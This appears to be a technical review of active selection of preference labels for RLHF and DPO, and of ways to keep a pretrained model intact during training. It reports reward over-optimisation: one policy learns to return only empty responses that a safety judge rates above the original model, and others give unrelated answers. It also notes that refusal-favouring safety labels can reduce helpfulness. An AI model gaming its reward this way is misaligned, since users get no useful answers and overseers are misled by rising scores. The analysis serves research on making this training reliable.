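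Helpfulness may transfer between subjects more easily than safety does. Karouzos and colleagues trained policies on preferences about engineering questions and tested them on cooking. The gap between win rates on the two subjects was never much more than 8 points. The gap was small partly because the judge didn't penalize policies for answering cooking questions like an engineer. When a judge did penalize this, the policies trained only on engineering data lost another 3 to 4 points.

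Their summarisation experiment also suggests that, for a new task, a developer may do better to collect labels for a small set of comparisons from that task than to reuse a large, carefully chosen set from another. They trained Llama with DPO on comparisons that favoured a larger model's summaries. The policy's win rate on news articles was 62.9% when the training comparisons came from Reddit posts and 78.5% when they came from news articles. Using only a tenth of the news comparisons still gave 77.1%.

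Reusing safety comparisons for helpfulness, or the reverse, could even do harm. Safety labels often favour refusals, and a reward model that learns to score refusals higher in general would make a policy less helpful. None of these studies used comparisons actively chosen for one task to train a policy for the other.

### An experiment to measure cross-task transfer

A direct test would start with one base model and one proxy reward model that had trained on a small, equal amount of safety and helpfulness data. It would then need four sets of 2,000 new comparisons:

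1. Safety comparisons chosen by conflict
2. Safety comparisons chosen at random
3. Helpfulness comparisons chosen by conflict
4. Helpfulness comparisons chosen at random

The experimenters would fine-tune a separate copy of the reward model on each set and use each copy to train a policy. They would train a fifth policy with the original reward model, using no new labels. All five policies would train on the same prompts from both tasks, with the same KL penalty and number of steps. The experimenters would then score each policy on both tasks.

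For helpfulness, the benefit that carries over from choosing safety labels well is

transfer gain = (score with conflict-chosen safety labels) − (score with random safety labels)

The benefit from choosing helpfulness labels well is

home gain = (score with conflict-chosen helpfulness labels) − (score with random helpfulness labels)

Suppose the model's helpfulness win rate is 54% with conflict-chosen safety labels and 53% with random ones. With helpfulness labels, the rates are 60% and 56%. Choosing by conflict therefore adds 1 point when the labels are about safety (the transfer gain) and 4 points when they are about helpfulness (the home gain), so a quarter of the benefit transfers. But if the model reaches 55% with no new labels, both sets of safety labels have made it less helpful, which a comparison with random selection alone would not show. The same calculation in the other direction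 would show whether helpfulness labels affect safety.

The experiment would need many runs to detect a gain this small. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs per method give a standard error of 0.95 points on the difference, so a true gain of 1 point could easily be missed. Twenty runs per method would reduce it to 0.47 points. Each run should also use newly drawn random sets, since some sets will give better results than others by chance.

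Models could supply the labels for most of these runs, but a different model should do the final scoring, and the test should include harmless prompts such as the yogurt question. At least one run should use human labels throughout. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active methods on simulated control tasks, and none beat random selection when crowdworkers supplied the labels. Human labels for all four sets would cost about $10,400 at Banerjee and colleagues' price.

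The experimenters could then test whether the same labels can be reused across models by training a base model from another family on them. To test unseen categories, they could remove four types of harm from all the training data, including the PPO prompts and the pool of new comparisons, and score the policies on those four separately.

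## Does selection beat random choice when the pretrained model is strong?

Conflict-aware sampling relies on the base model having already learned a great deal. A model that has learned many useful concepts may be better at identifying which labels would improve it. But it may also need so little further training that labels for randomly chosen examples do almost as well. There is evidence for both effects, but it comes from very different tasks.

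### Red squares, blue circles and waterbirds

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) studied *task ambiguity*, which arises when the training examples fit more than one rule. For example, a classifier trained only on red squares from one class and blue circles from another could be sorting by colour or by shape. One labelled blue square would show which rule is intended, which even a thousand more red squares couldn't do.

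Their clearest test used Waterbirds, a dataset whose creators pasted photos of birds onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier can do well by looking only at the background. In the test set, half of the backgrounds don't match. Only the mismatched 5% of training images, such as a duck in a forest, show whether the label depends on the bird or the background.

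Tamkin and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 320 more, five at a time, choosing those the classifier was least confident about. With a pretrained image model, this rule matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth as many labels. With all 360 labels, it was 11 points more accurate than random selection on average, and about 25 points more accurate on mismatched images. The rule selected many more mismatched images than the roughly 16 expected in a random draw of 320.

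The savings were smaller on three other datasets. Random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels to identify animals in wildlife photos, 1.6 times as many to detect people in street and park scenes, and 1.3 times as many to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews.

Without pretraining, the same rule did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. It selected more images with water backgrounds, whether or not the bird matched, while with pretrained networks it selected images where the bird and background didn't match.

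### Why pretraining might help

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features *linearly separable*, meaning a weighted sum of the network's internal values is enough to tell them apart. Suppose a network represents bird type and background as separate numbers, each +1 for water and −1 for land. After training mostly on images where the two match, the classifier might add them. A duck on a lake scores 2, which the logistic function turns into 88% confidence that it is a waterbird. A duck in a forest scores 0, or 50%, so a rule that selects low-confidence images will pick it. If the network doesn't represent the two features separately, the mismatched image won't stand out as unusual.

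To test this, they trained a linear classifier on each network's internal values to sort images into the four combinations of bird and background. It was right 40% of the time with the pretrained network and 31% with the untrained one, compared with 25% for random guessing. This supports the explanation, but the pretrained network still doesn't separate the four groups cleanly, and pretraining changes many other things about a network.

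The rule's advantage over random selection also shrank when Tamkin and colleagues made the decisive images, those with mismatched backgrounds, more common. The rule did no better than random selection, or did worse, on satellite photos and images of tumour tissue, which look very different from the pictures the model was pretrained on. So a strong pretrained model helped when it had relevant concepts and the pool contained a few examples that could settle an ambiguity.

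### The Active Preference Learning rule

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to DPO. Their method, Active Preference Learning (APL), selects in two stages. It first ranks prompts by the policy's *entropy*, estimated as

entropy of a prompt = average of −log π(y|x) over several sampled responses

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. The method keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, generates a pair of responses to each, and sends annotators the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, regardless of which response has the higher reward.

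A large gap means that the policy is confident about which response people will prefer, so this second stage is nearly the opposite of choosing uncertain examples. Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs on which the policy is confident and wrong. In DPO, as in reward-model training, surprising labels cause stronger corrections. With a gap of 3, the correction has a weight of 0.95 if the label contradicts the policy and 0.05 if it agrees. With a gap of 0, the weight is 0.5 whichever response people prefer.

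The argument is weaker if the policy's confidence is justified, because a gap of 3 then means the policy is right 95% of the time. The average weight is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.09, less than a fifth of the 0.5 weight for a tie. A confident pair has a larger average weight than a tie only if the policy is wrong more than half the time. The rule could still help by avoiding near-identical responses, since the full correction also depends on how much the two responses differ.

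Muldrew and colleagues found that choosing by reward gap picked up many confident mistakes. They tested it on positive film reviews and summaries of Reddit posts, using models with about 800 million parameters, GPT-4 as the annotator and judge, and nine random seeds. Choosing by reward gap raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points over random selection. On film reviews, the win rate with 256 labels was 82%, against 76% for random selection. With 768 labels, it was 90%, or 92% when the method also used entropy, against 88% for random selection. Entropy alone did about as well as random selection.

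A difference of a few points in win rate can correspond to a large saving in labels. On film reviews, the reward-gap rule reached 82% with 256 labels. Random selection reached 84% with 512, so it would have needed roughly 450 to reach 82%. But the rule's advantage shrank as the number of labels grew, and the models were small even for 2024.

Selecting pairs with large implicit reward gaps did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B when Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO, although it did well on Gemma-2B and in the first round on Llama. They suggest that large gaps reveal mistakes early in training, when the implicit rewards are often wrong, but mostly mark pairs that the policy already ranks correctly once the rewards improve.

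### Twenty-seven comparisons with random selection

The broadest test of APL on newer models is *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Giyeong Oh and colleagues. They compared APL with random selection at the same labelling budget, using online DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses throughout training. They first trained each base model (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset, then measured the final policy's win rate against the model from that first step.

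Oh and colleagues used prompts from HH-RLHF for the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks and prompts from UltraFeedback for instruction following, with 10,000 examples per task. The judges supplied both the training labels and the win rates. They included DeBERTa (an older and weaker reward model), Skywork-Reward-V2, Beaver-7B (a safety reward model), and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers also measured capability change as the average change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

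They tested 27 combinations of task, judge and base model, each with three seeds. These seven show how much the results varied:

| Task | Judge | Base model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Capability change, random | Capability change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
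| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. Oh and colleagues conclude that APL offers little to no benefit, but some of their results are worse for APL than that. Random selection won all six comparisons judged by GPT-5 models, which should give the most reliable labels. On harmlessness with Qwen3-1.7B, it led by 18.7 points, and the win rates varied by only about a point between seeds. On following instructions, policies trained with APL won 49% of the time when GPT-5 or GPT-5-nano was the judge,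 so the labels had not improved them over the model they started from.

APL was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues treat this as a strong reason not to use it. Their objection is fair when a cheap model supplies the labels, but weaker when people do. If renting the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. Even if each cycle produced only one label, that would add little to Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per human comparison. The better reason not to use APL is that it usually failed to improve the policy.

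### One failed run in three

APL seems to have a different benefit for Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge. With random selection, the model lost 9.55 points of benchmark accuracy on average, while APL left it unchanged. But the standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points. Three runs would produce those figures if two barely changed and the third lost about 28 points.

The same calculation explains some of APL's largest leads in win rate. When DeBERTa judged Llama-3.2-3B on harmlessness, random selection averaged 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. That fits two runs at about 96% and one at about 29%. APL averaged 96.5%, so it was probably no better than random selection in the two successful runs.

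Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may prevent such collapses when training is fragile. APL avoided them better than random selection did on harmlessness, but it had at least as many problems on instruction following. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points under APL and gained 1.1 under random selection. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

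The standard deviation of capability change was above 10 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three of the 27 with APL. If each of these reflects one failed run, 6 of 81 runs failed with random selection and 3 of 81 with APL. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### A rising win rate and empty responses

Oh and colleagues also followed one run in which Gemma-2B trained against the Beaver judge. They sampled 16 responses at several points:

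| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | Not reported |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | Not reported |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | Not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | Above 70% |

By the end of training, the policy gave only empty responses, yet the judge preferred them to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time. An empty response can't contain anything harmful, which may be why it scored well on these prompts. Anyone who looked only at the win rate would have thought training was working.

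Training against DeBERTa led to a different failure. One Llama policy replied that the election wasn't rigged when asked what naphthalene does, and mentioned a school in Connecticut when asked for a businessman's home address. This is an extreme form of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues described, and the labels came from a model meant to represent human preferences.

The benchmarks may miss some of this damage because most of them are multiple-choice tests that check which listed answer the model gives the highest probability. A policy could pass such a test even if it had stopped writing answers. Counting empty responses and reading a few dozen outputs would be a quick extra check.

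### Fixed pools and fresh responses

The Waterbirds pool is fixed, and about one in twenty of its images is decisive. In online DPO, the policy keeps generating new responses, and Oh and colleagues suspect that most of these responses are useful enough for random selection to work well. Their explanation fits Tamkin and colleagues' finding that selection helped less as decisive images became more common.

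Fresh responses can't be the whole explanation, though. Muldrew and colleagues also generated new pairs from the current policy in every round. When they made a single update after each batch, which is closer to online DPO, the reward-gap rule still clearly beat random selection on film reviews over three seeds. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used fresh responses, and they gained from choosing pairs where an ensemble disagreed.

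The labeling budget may matter more. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, when APL's lead was already shrinking. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps on a set of 10,000 examples and report only the final win rates, so APL might have been ahead earlier in training. Win rates after 250, 500 and 1,000 labels would show whether APL saves labels when they are scarce, which is when a developer would most want to use it.

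### Classification and preference

A single label in a classification task can rule out an explanation. For example, labelling the blue square shows whether colour or shape determines the class. A preference between two decent answers is seldom as decisive, and different people may prefer different answers. Tamkin and colleagues warn that their approach needs labels with little noise.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) give further evidence that rules that work for classifiers can fail with language models. They adapted five difficulty measures from classification research to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. On three question-answering datasets, random selection was usually as good as choosing the hardest examples, and often better.

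They then grouped the examples into clusters by their internal representations, and measured how closely the clusters in each selection matched those in the full dataset. Random selection always matched best. The further a selection was from the full dataset, the lower the model's accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Hard examples tend to come from a few parts of the data, so a model trained only on them gets too few examples from the rest.

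A small random sample can miss rare kinds of examples. Pandia and colleagues tested this on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many subjects and types of task. Taking one example from each cluster gave better results than random selection in most of their tests. With 5% of the data, this method scored 62.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for training on everything. Choosing the 1% of examples that the model predicted least accurately did much worse than random selection on coding, scoring 6.5 against 30.8.

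This may help explain APL's poor results, since its first stage picks the prompts with the highest entropy and has no term for variety. Like PACS, entropy depends on length, so it will tend to favour prompts that lead to long answers. However, Pandia and colleagues trained models to imitate existing answers and collected no preferences.

Random selection isn't always best in fine-tuning either. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), a larger model writes training examples for a smaller one. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples to match the best selection rules, and the most successful rule chose cases where the smaller model was uncertain. Two rules designed to choose varied examples did little better than random selection, which conflicts with Pandia and colleagues' results. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025)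 finds that when the pool contains millions of examples, many published rules do worse than random selection, but a simple rule based on the model's internal representations does better.

### Which gap should a rule look for?

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, APL, which looks for pairs with large gaps in implicit reward. Researchers disagree about whether large gaps are better. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends small ones because they lead to stronger corrections, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also favours pairs that are nearly tied. But *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that Llama-3-8B had a win rate of 34.6% when trained on pairs with similar rewards, compared with 48.2% when trained on pairs that were further apart.

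Part of the disagreement comes from using "gap" for two different things. The implicit reward gap measures how strongly the policy already prefers one response. The gap in *Finding the Sweet Spot* comes from a separate reward model and estimates how much better one response is. The most useful pair for DPO may have a small implicit reward gap and a large reward-model gap, meaning that one response is clearly better but the policy hasn't learned to prefer it. APL can't identify such pairs because it uses no separate reward model. Melikidze and colleagues' gap-seeking rules use one, which may be why they beat random selection by a wide margin in DPO.

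Tests on simulated control tasks also show that the choice of rule matters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared several rules across five ways of estimating reward uncertainty, with 12 seeds each. Only one rule did at least as well as random selection with all five estimation methods. It chooses the comparison expected to reveal the most about the reward. A developer who tried only one of the other rules might have concluded that active selection doesn't work.

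### Is the strength of the base model to blame?

Oh and colleagues argue that strong pretrained models leave little for selection to improve. That is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of model strength, because their base models differ in design, size and training data. APL's results also show no clear pattern by size. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, APL trailed random selection by 19 points on the 1.7B model, 3 on the 2B model and 7 on the 3B model.

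The largest model had seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the far larger models that leading companies train. Lin and colleagues expect selection rules to differ less on larger models, but they also tested nothing above that size. Tamkin and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by comparing the same network with and without it, but they didn't study language models that write answers.

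Researchers could run a similar experiment with the Pythia language models, which are available in versions saved at many points during pretraining. They could give five versions of one model the same instruction tuning, then compare the effect of labels for selected examples with that of labels for randomly chosen ones. If strong pretraining makes selection unnecessary, the advantage of selection should shrink from the earliest version to the latest. If pretraining helps a model identify which labels would be most useful, the advantage should grow.

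### Does the negative result apply to conflict-guided selection?

Oh and colleagues didn't test conflict-aware sampling, which differs from APL in both selection and training. APL selects examples using the policy's uncertainty and confidence, then trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Conflict-aware sampling selects them by comparing the base model with a separate reward model, uses the labels to correct the reward model, and then trains the policy on every prompt. Selecting a narrow set of prompts therefore doesn't limit which prompts the policy is trained on, though it could still distort the reward model.

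Conflict-aware sampling also starts with a fixed set of prompts, which makes it more like the Waterbirds experiment. If serious conflicts occur on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten such prompts. Selection could then have a large advantage if the conflicts reveal real mistakes. If conflicts are common, a random sample will already include many of them.

The collapsed runs in Oh and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution, however. A single one could move a three-run average by more than 20 points, and Liu and colleagues reported only one result for each setting of conflict-aware sampling. Conflict-aware sampling beat random selection in all 12 reported comparisons, which would be unlikely if every result were independent noise. But the comparisons shared models, datasets and perhaps random baselines, so they provide less evidence than 12 separate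 experiments would.

The run with empty responses also shows how the method could miss a serious failure. In the first round, the method samples responses from the base model, which rarely writes nothing, so annotators might never see that the reward model overrates empty responses. After training, the method samples from the new policy instead. If that policy returns eight empty responses to a prompt, there is no conflict to measure.

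A fair test would add conflict-aware sampling to Oh and colleagues' experiment, with both a weak judge, such as DeBERTa, and a strong one. It would also need a version of random selection that used its labels to refine a reward model. Three seeds would be too few to detect a difference of a few points. The experimenters should also count failed runs separately, because a method that is slightly worse every time can have the same average as one that usually works but occasionally destroys the model.

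## What keeps the pretrained model intact

Some of the runs in *Random Is Hard to Beat* wrecked the model even as its win rate rose. A developer who wants to avoid this and leave the pretrained model "intact" could mean three different things:

1. **Its response probabilities stay close to the base model's.** KL divergence measures this.
2. **Its general abilities stay at the same level.** Benchmarks in subjects such as maths and coding measure this.
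3. **Its existing good behaviour stays in place.** For example, it still refuses the dangerous requests it used to refuse, and still answers the harmless questions it used to answer.

Training can preserve a model's abilities without keeping its outputs close to the original model's, and vice versa. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic puzzles. Its KL divergence from the original model reached 70.6, but its average accuracy on other tasks didn't fall. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and it lost 14 points on other tasks with a divergence of only 3.0. The comparison is rough because KL adds up over the tokens of a response, and some tasks need longer responses than others.

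Good behaviour can also disappear without much effect on the average KL. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with something dangerous. The base model refuses 99% of these requests, and the trained policy refuses 1%. The KL divergence on those prompts is about 4.5, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0045 if nothing else has changed. A maths benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem either.

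### How a label reaches the policy

Liu and colleagues suggest that SHF-CAS can help "preserve the integrity of strong base models". The method sends only a few examples to people, which does not necessarily mean that it changes the model only slightly. Those labels train only the reward model, and the policy then trains on every prompt, labelled or not.

How much the policy changes depends on the rewards, the KL penalty, the learning rate and the number of training steps, so using fewer labels doesn't by itself make the change smaller. It could even make the change larger if it made the reward model's scores more extreme.

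With DPO, labels change the policy directly, so the number of labels matters more. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They measured how much accuracy the model lost on five general benchmarks, and how much more often it gave the preferred response in a test pair the higher probability:

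| Training data | Comparisons | Benchmark points lost | Preference points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43,835 | 5.35 | 3.76 |
| Random 5% | About 2,190 | 2.09 | 3.16 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | About 2,190 | 5.18 | 5.64 |
| BALIGN, 5% | About 2,190 | 0.86 | 4.61 |

Selective DPO keeps the comparisons that are easiest for similar models to learn. With Kim and colleagues' batch size, training on 5% of the data takes about 50 updates, compared with about 1,030 for the full set. Those 50 updates did nearly as much damage as the 1,030, so the choice of comparisons can matter as much as their number.

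BALIGN is Kim and colleagues' own rule. It avoids pairs with large differences in length, pairs that share a lot of vocabulary with general benchmark data, and pairs with an extreme *reference margin*:

reference margin = (log-probability per token of the preferred response) − (log-probability per token of the rejected response)

Both values come from the base model. Kim and colleagues split the comparisons into five equal groups by how extreme this margin was. Training on the least extreme group lowered benchmark performance by 0.08 points, while training on the most extreme group lowered it by 3.48. The model also learned less about people's preferences from the most extreme group.

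A large positive margin means that the base model already favours the right response. DPO still updates the model on such a pair, because every pair starts with the same weight. A large negative margin means that the base model strongly favours the response people rejected, so training has to overturn something the model has learned firmly. A developer who searches for such conflicts between the base model and the annotator, and trains the policy on them directly, might pick some of the most damaging pairs. SHF-CAS avoids this risk by using the labels to correct the reward model.

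Kim and colleagues report one result per setting, and their preference measure doesn't show whether the model writes better responses. BALIGN also uses labels that have already been collected, since the sign of the margin depends on which response people preferred. But a developer could calculate the size of the margin before buying a label and use it to screen candidate examples.

### What the KL penalty costs

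The KL penalty is the usual protection against an error in the reward model. Suppose the base model gives a bad response to some prompt 1% of the time, and the proxy reward overrates it by 5 points compared with every other response. If the other responses deserve equal scores, the formula for the best policy gives the bad response a new probability of

0.01 · exp(5/β) / (0.99 + 0.01 · exp(5/β))

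With β = 1, this is about 60%. With β = 5, it is about 2.7%, so the stronger penalty almost cancels the error.

But the same penalty also holds back corrections that the developer wants. Suppose that on a second prompt, which asks for something dangerous, the base model refuses only 20% of the time, and the proxy reward correctly scores a refusal 5 points above the alternatives. The table compares raising β with correcting the reward model, so that it overrates the bad response by only 1 point:

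| | Base model | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 1, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad response to the first prompt | 1% | 60% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Refusal of the second prompt | 20% | 97% | 40% | 97% |

Correcting the reward works as well against the bad response as making the penalty five times stronger, and it doesn't slow the wanted change. This is a good reason to use labels to find errors in the reward model, if the selection rule can find them. Only the penalty limits the effect of an error that no annotator sees. These figures describe the best possible policy under each reward, which real training usually doesn't reach.

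Liu and colleagues include a KL penalty in their objective but don't report the value of β they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection in their experiments came from better rewards and how much from the penalty.

### Fixed and moving references

The calculation assumes that the penalty always compares the policy with the original base model. In SHF-CAS, the trained policy becomes the new base model after each round, so the penalty starts again from zero. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its best policy, then after k rounds

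π_k(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

After k rounds, this gives the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k. With β = 5, the bad response has a probability of 2.7% after one round, 6.9% after two, 17% after three, 36% after four and 60% after five. Five rounds with β = 5 therefore give the same policy as one round with β = 1, so the benefit of the stronger penalty is lost.

New labels might correct the reward during training, but annotators may never see an overrated response, because its conflict score can fall as training makes the response more likely. Liu and colleagues ran only one round in their main experiments, so this problem doesn't affect those results.

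Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a reference that moves after every batch. It is a running average of the policy's parameters, which they call the *anchor*:

new anchor = η · (old anchor) + (1 − η) · (new policy parameters)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1. If the parameters moved steadily in one direction, the anchor would trail them by η/(1 − η) batches. Asghari and colleagues don't report η, but if it were 0.99, the lag would be 99 batches. Their algorithm uses 20,000 labels in about 310 batches, by which point the policy could be about three times as far from its starting point as from the anchor. This kind of penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but the policy can still eventually move any distance from its starting point.

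A moving reference lets the policy improve more than a fixed one would allow. A developer who uses one can still record the KL divergence from the original base model after every round. If that divergence keeps rising while the gold reward or human ratings level off, the extra movement is probably not improving the policy.

Keeping the reference model fixed isn't enough to keep the policy close to it. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the reference model never changed, but some policies still collapsed, including one that ended up giving only empty responses. In DPO, the loss applies β only to the training pairs, so it doesn't directly penalise the policy's overall divergence from the reference.

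### Training on the model's own responses

Training often damages a model less when it uses responses that the model itself has just written, which researchers call *on-policy* data. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of teaching models a task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 for the rest. They then tested the models on other tasks, including maths problems and two safety tests. The table shows the change in percentage points, and a negative loss means that accuracy on the other tasks improved:

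| Model | Task learned | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
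| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues removed it, reinforcement learning gave similar results in every case except Llama's training on instructions. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers also caused little forgetting, as long as the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, before training, didn't give the same protection.

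*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that on-policy training helps keep the pretrained model intact because, of the many policies that can solve a task, it tends to find one close to the original. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding correct answers can raise A to 75% and B to 25%, keeping their proportions, for a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original model. Imitating a teacher that always gives B also makes every answer correct, but the divergence is 2.30.

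Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science and tool use under dozens of settings, with no KL penalty. The model's KL divergence from the base model on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, it accounted for 96%, while the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34–58%. The small network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when it was taught the correct solution closest to its starting point. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how far the model's outputs move from the base model's than on which algorithm is used.

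Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. That corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting. KL is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace testing the model's abilities.

A more serious problem with applying these results to alignment is that both studies rewarded answers a program could check, so the reward was nearly always right. A reward model trained on human comparisons makes mistakes. The policy that ended up giving empty responses had also been trained on its own output. On-policy training finds a way to earn a high reward that is close to the starting model, but it can still ruin the model if the reward favours bad responses.

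Training on responses from other models doesn't always damage the pretrained model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a method related to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning when it used fixed responses from other sources. But in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments with responses from 30 other models, the best selection rules made the policy more accurate at school maths.

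### Low-rank updates

Another approach is to limit which changes training can make to the network. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

new W = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192.

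Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on maths, science and coding. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning close to its original level, and a rank of 1 was enough.

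Their explanation is that refusing is a simple behaviour, which a model can learn by changing its weights in very few directions. Full fine-tuning changes them in many more, and some of those changes interfere with reasoning. In their simplified theory, the damage from choosing too high a rank is

damage ∝ (rank beyond what the new behaviour needs) / (complexity of the ability to preserve)

Reasoning is complex, so it can tolerate some excess. The theory predicts less protection for simpler abilities, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA no longer worked well when the goal was to preserve instruction following. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), however, recommends LoRA as a safety patch that preserves the performance of instruction-tuned models. It doesn't test LoRA with reinforcement learning, so its results may not carry over to methods such as SHF-CAS.

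LoRA can also reduce forgetting partly by reducing learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of classification tasks. Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but average final accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA.

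A low LoRA rank also does not prevent a policy from exploiting a bad reward. Every DPO run in *Random Is Hard to Beat* used LoRA with a rank of 32, including the ones that collapsed. A very harmful change can be as simple as always returning an empty response.

### Replaying earlier data

Developers can also mix some of the model's earlier training data into the new training, which researchers call *replay*. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. Pretraining data is often secret or too large to handle, but a language model can generate similar text itself. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the original post-training data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super with new examples from the unmodified model, chosen to preserve skills such as chat and reasoning.

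Replay, or mixing general text into fine-tuning, can help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay made small models learn up to 1.87 times as much from each example of the target task. With models of eight billion parameters, it raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

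These studies cover fine-tuning on new material, not training from human comparisons. OpenAI did use replay in RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022, when it mixed updates on pretraining text into PPO. This reduced the drops in performance on public benchmarks but didn't remove them all. None of the selection-rule experiments described earlier used replay, so we don't know whether well-chosen labels would still help preserve abilities with replay.

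Replay protects only what the replayed data covers. General web text may preserve knowledge and grammar but do little to preserve refusals. To protect good behaviour, a developer could save the base model's responses to a few thousand prompts it already handles well, have people check a sample, and include the saved responses in later training.

### What a preservation claim should report

A convincing claim that the pretrained model is intact needs a measurement for each of the three meanings. For response probabilities, this is the KL divergence from the original base model, on both the training prompts and unrelated ones. The highest values matter as well as the average, because the average can hide a large change on rare prompts. For general abilities, it is a comparison of benchmark scores before and after training, including some benchmarks that require the model to write full answers.

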